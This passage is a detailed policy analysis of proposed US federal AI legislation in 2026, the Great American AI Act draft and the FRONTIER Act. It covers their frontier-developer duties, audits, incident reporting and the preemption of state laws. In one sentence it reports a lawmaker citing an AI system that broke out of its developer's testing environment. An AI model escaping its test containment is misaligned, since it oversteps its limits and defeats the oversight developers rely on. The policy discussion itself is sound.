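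| Texas' ban on developing AI to make child abuse images or illegal deepfakes | Does not list it | Almost certain to fall | Probably falls for model training; general criminal law survives |
| Colorado's SB 189, which replaced its 2024 AI law | Does not list it | Almost certain to fall | Only rules on development fall |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Does not list it | Could go either way | Survives where operators can comply without retraining |

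Trahan's office gives AB 2013 and SB 942 only as examples, so it does not directly contradict Bullock. But the examples give the impression that few laws are at stake, and Bullock's reading of the text is more convincing. He says most AI safety advocates would support or at least tolerate the draft if it preempted only the three frontier laws and replaced them with similar federal rules. He urges the sponsors to say so in the text if that is what they intend. The examples from Trahan's office suggest a broader aim, since both laws cover other subjects.

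Bullock worries most about the laws that states have not yet written. He expects AI's risks to grow and states to respond with stronger rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which the draft would block. For this reason he considers the draft in its current form worse than no law, though he praises its federal rules. He wants Congress to narrow the preemption clause and pass the rest quickly. Without a proper law, he argues, the government will keep improvising as it did on June 12, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use.

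### Opposition from Democrats and the states

House Democrats had set up their own commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer. On the day of the release, the three said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu added on June 9 that it left out too many issues, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). He also said a bill needs real agreement among members and outside groups. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that his commission planned to offer its own framework by the end of the year, for use once Democrats controlled the House.

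Bullock replied that if this draft was not ambitious enough, it was hard to name a federal bill that was. He is right about catastrophic risk, but Lieu was complaining about breadth, and the draft has no rules on child safety or consumer privacy. Trahan herself told Hendrix that AI legislation has to come with a comprehensive privacy law. Lieu also expected a Democratic majority, which gave his party a reason to wait for better terms.

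A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress on June 16 to oppose the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Republicans made up nearly half of the signers, a larger share than in the letter against the defense bill seven months earlier, so Trahan's involvement had evidently not made the dispute partisan.

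In the letter published by ARI (2026), the legislators complained that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is an unfair description of the draft's frontier rules, which replace much of what California, New York and Illinois require. It is accurate for the other laws they mention, such as those on training with copyrighted works or on models that discriminate against workers and homebuyers. The legislators also predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws that Congress never meant to preempt. Companies would have good reason to try, because the wording is so uncertain.

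The 36 attorneys general who opposed preemption in a November 2025 letter wrote it before the draft existed, so the letter does not address the draft's federal rules or the enforcement role the draft offers them. Their concern that preemption would slow state responses would still apply to laws on model development.

### Safety and consumer groups

Advocacy groups began pressing Trahan before they had seen the text. On May 21, a coalition that had fought preemption for a year urged her to reject any deal with Obernolte, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption.

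ARI mainly argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that development and deployment can't be cleanly separated in practice. Only developers control the training data and the model's weights, so only they can make a biased or dangerous model fundamentally safer. They also hold the records that might prove discrimination. A state that could regulate only deployers would be regulating companies that often can't fix the problem. ARI goes too far in saying that only retraining will work, since a company can also filter a chatbot's answers or refuse to offer it to children. But its point about evidence is strong. A job applicant who suspects that an algorithm rejected her because of her race may need information about how the developer trained it, and under the draft a state might not be able to require developers to keep or disclose that information.

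Trahan replied that drawing the line is difficult but possible, and that the EU's AI Act already has separate rules for general-purpose models. She asked critics to show her where the text fails and said she would fix wording that threatened consumer protection or civil rights law. She also said the expiry date would help correct any mistakes, an argument that offers little to people harmed before then.

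On June 18 more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and Common Cause, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. In their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they accept that some of its provisions are worthwhile but argue that Congress could pass those separately. They ignore why Obernolte had agreed to those provisions. The groups did not oppose every national law. "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," they wrote, as quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). A floor would keep the federal duties but give up the single national standard that Obernolte had wanted from the start.

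AI safety groups had more mixed feelings about the draft, though not about preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that this one did not.

### Republicans and industry

Republican leaders did not rally behind Obernolte. Scalise said he would look to Guthrie and the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead. He supported preempting "bad local policies" but did not say which laws he meant or how long preemption should last. The preemption the White House requested in March could cover laws on the use of AI that the draft would leave in place. The White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

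Technology companies' trade groups were friendlier to the draft, and Hendrix lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council among its supporters. NetChoice backed the effort in general but called the audits "aggressive" and worried that they would expose trade secrets. The audits were among the main things Trahan had obtained in return for preemption, so weakening them to satisfy NetChoice would have made the draft even harder to defend to Democrats. *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported both the audits and a single federal standard but recommended that the sponsors improve the details.

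Trahan also faced opposition in her home state, where Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible asked her on June 17 to reconsider preemption. She answered that the plan reshapes state power rather than taking it away, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). She and Obernolte never introduced the full draft. On July 23 they introduced a bill based on one part of it, the rules for large frontier developers, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

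## The FRONTIER Act and where it stands

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after he and Trahan released their draft. Trahan and the four other members who had joined the June release also sponsored the bill, giving it three Republican and three Democratic sponsors at the start. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is 74 pages long, compared with 269 for the draft. It would permanently bar some state laws, though far fewer than the draft would have barred.

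Trahan gave up the expiry date she had wanted for preemption. In return, the federal duties no longer expire either.

The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission odd, because the bill sets up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a safety incident. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it.

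The bill also drops CAISI and the $100 million a year that the draft authorized for it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, receive incident reports and license auditors. Another LessWrong commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint this official, while the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The bill authorizes no money for the job, and the Under Secretary could charge large developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them. The official would have just 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on the licensing of auditors.

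### Duties by size of developer

The draft sorted developers by revenue. The bill adds a test of how much they spend on AI, and a third class at the top:

| Class | Size, counted over the past three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
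| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration, including major owners; regular reports on risks from internal use of models |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed auditor at least every six months |

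Companies in the higher classes also have all the duties of the lower ones. Under the spending test, a laboratory with modest sales and an enormous training budget would have to publish a safety framework, which it might have avoided under the draft. But fewer companies would now need a licensed audit. A developer that spent $10 billion on AI and took in $4 billion over three years would not need one.

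The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness, especially for the computing threshold, because advances in algorithmic efficiency let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The Under Secretary must consider such advances, but if a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

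The yearly compliance audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while the licensed auditor, which the bill still calls an independent verification organization, judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law.

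Bullock had warned that a developer could ignore its auditor under the June draft. The bill would make that more awkward, because the auditor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or meant to do about the recommendations. The auditor would give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary. Still, no provision plainly requires the company to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a court would have to decide how much power that phrase confers.

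The act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals allowed on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for the same reason. That limit might have prevented the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, though an administration could probably avoid it by giving a different reason.

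The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours, which matches New York and Illinois. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill would only partly achieve that, because developers would report to the Under Secretary in confidence, though state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2028, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

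### What Section 9 would do to state laws

The June draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Section 9(b) of the bill instead bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks, and of how a developer tests for and manages them;
- audits, assessments or certification by outsiders of a developer's work on those risks;
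- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The savings clauses would protect four kinds of state law. States could enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, and could regulate those who deploy or use AI, as long as those rules put no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. They could also protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI, and set rules for how their own agencies buy and use it.

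The bill does not define "new," and the word could be read in two ways. It could cover obligations that go beyond those in the federal law, so a state could keep rules that match the federal ones. Or it could cover obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, which would leave SB 53 untouched. The sponsors clearly did not intend the second meaning. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. (Illinois has now enacted SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).) But judges give more weight to a law's text than to a sponsor's summary, so Congress would do better to define the word.

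If the clause covers existing laws, most of SB 53 would be preempted. California could no longer require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports or to report incidents to the state. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since an employee's complaint is not a disclosure or report by the developer. They would partly make up for what the sponsors dropped, at least in California.

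It is unclear whether California could still make companies follow a safety plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to design and implement a plan and to post it publicly. Section 9(b) covers the posting but does not clearly cover the implementation, which is not a disclosure, an audit, or an incident report.

The same gap could matter more for future laws. A state could not require a developer to get a safety certificate before releasing a model, because the bill lists certification among the barred subjects. But a state law that ordered developers to protect their model weights in a particular way seems to fall outside all three areas. Developers would argue that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme. They could cite the savings clause on AI use, which excludes duties on developers over training and release, as evidence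 that Congress meant to keep those subjects for itself. But that exclusion only limits what the clause protects and does not bar any state law. Read literally, the bill would stop states from asking companies how they handle catastrophic risk but leave states some freedom to regulate how they handle it. That result is odd because Obernolte wants Congress, rather than the states, to decide how companies build these models.

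AB 2013, California's law on training data, would very likely remain in force under the bill, although Trahan's office had listed it among the laws that the June draft would preempt. The bill covers disclosures about a model's training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, and a general summary of training data usually does not.

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act should also survive. Under the draft, a court might have asked whether chatbot operators could comply without retraining their models. That question is mostly irrelevant under the bill, because rules on how a chatbot treats children fall outside the three areas and the savings clause for minors also protects them. An Idaho rule that made developers report incidents to the state would be harder to classify, because both the incident-reporting bar and the clause for minors would cover it. Idaho should still prevail, since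 under the bill nothing in the section affects state authority to protect minors.

Incident reporting is the one area where the clause may reach well beyond frontier models. The bar on state disclosure and audit rules applies only to catastrophic risks, but the bar on incident reporting applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase with no such limit. If a state required companies that make diagnostic AI for hospitals to report dangerous errors, a company could argue that Section 9(b) forbids it. The state would reply that the heading refers to "frontier AI" and that the bill's examples mostly concern catastrophic harm. The state has the better argument, but adding a few words to the clause would settle the matter.

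### Who changed position

Bullock considered the June draft worse than no law, mainly because of its preemption clause. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act largely followed his advice to narrow that clause, and he called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. He still saw flaws in it and thought passing such a bill would be "a pretty heavy lift".

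Others in the collection were more reserved. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, found the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far and asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

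That request points to a real defect, because Section 9 has no delayed start and states would lose their powers on the day the bill became law. Developers would have up to a year to publish the federal safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports. Very large developers would not have to hire a licensed auditor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first license. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then approved an auditor at once, companies could still wait about 18 months after enactment to hire one.

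Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned against the draft, made the delay its first objection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson said the audit market would take years to develop while preemption would take effect immediately. He is right about the order of events, but only Illinois, of the three states, requires audits, so California and New York would lose more from the delay in safety frameworks. Carson also objected to the lack of an expiry date and questioned whether developers should decide if a dangerous model's benefits justify releasing it, given their strong incentive to say yes. A licensed auditor would review that judgment for the very largest companies but could not veto a release.

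Trahan's collection of endorsements includes none from state officials. The narrower preemption clause addresses some of the concerns the 203 state legislators raised in June, because it no longer covers laws on copyrighted training data or discriminatory models. But it would still stop states from writing their own rules for frontier developers, a power the legislators wanted to keep. Because the clause has no expiry date, they would lose that power permanently.

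### Progress in Congress

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action, such as a hearing, a markup (the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it), or a floor vote. Obernolte sits on both committees but chairs neither.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was probably not among them, because it had no committee vote on record as of September 9. The article does highlight a measure that sounds like it, with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements for developers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

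A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws. The White House instead sought voluntary commitments. On September 29 companies signed an accord with President Trump, and on December 3 the administration said that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Voluntary commitments lack the FRONTIER Act's penalties and cannot displace state law, so these companies still have to comply with SB 53. But the commitments may weaken the case for the bill among Republicans who prefer light regulation, since the largest developers would be audited anyway.

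### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and on November 19 Trahan proposed revisions to the bill. The most important would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep or adopt stricter ones. She also proposed a power to order corrections and a new office in the Commerce Department.

All three changes address weaknesses in the July text. A floor would let New York, for instance, demand incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72. Congress could also write the floor to keep state rules in force until the federal duties begin, which would close the gap before then. A power to order corrections would settle whether a company can disregard its auditor. The new office would make it clearer who carries out the Under Secretary's duties, though Congress would still have to fund it.

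Obernolte had accepted federal duties on developers in exchange for a single national standard. With the floor in Trahan's revisions, the bill would keep those duties but no longer set a single standard. It is unclear whether he would support that version. Either way, he will have less control over the outcome, because Republicans will lose their House committee chairmanships in January, including his on the Science subcommittee.

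Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump, who wants a single national standard, can veto whatever Congress passes. A floor might pass a Democratic House and then fail for lack of Republican support, much as the 2025 proposals failed for lack of Democratic support.

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number and start again in committee. They would also face competing proposals. An outline of the SAFE AI Act appeared on the same day as Trahan's revisions, and Lieu's Democratic commission had planned its own framework for the new majority.
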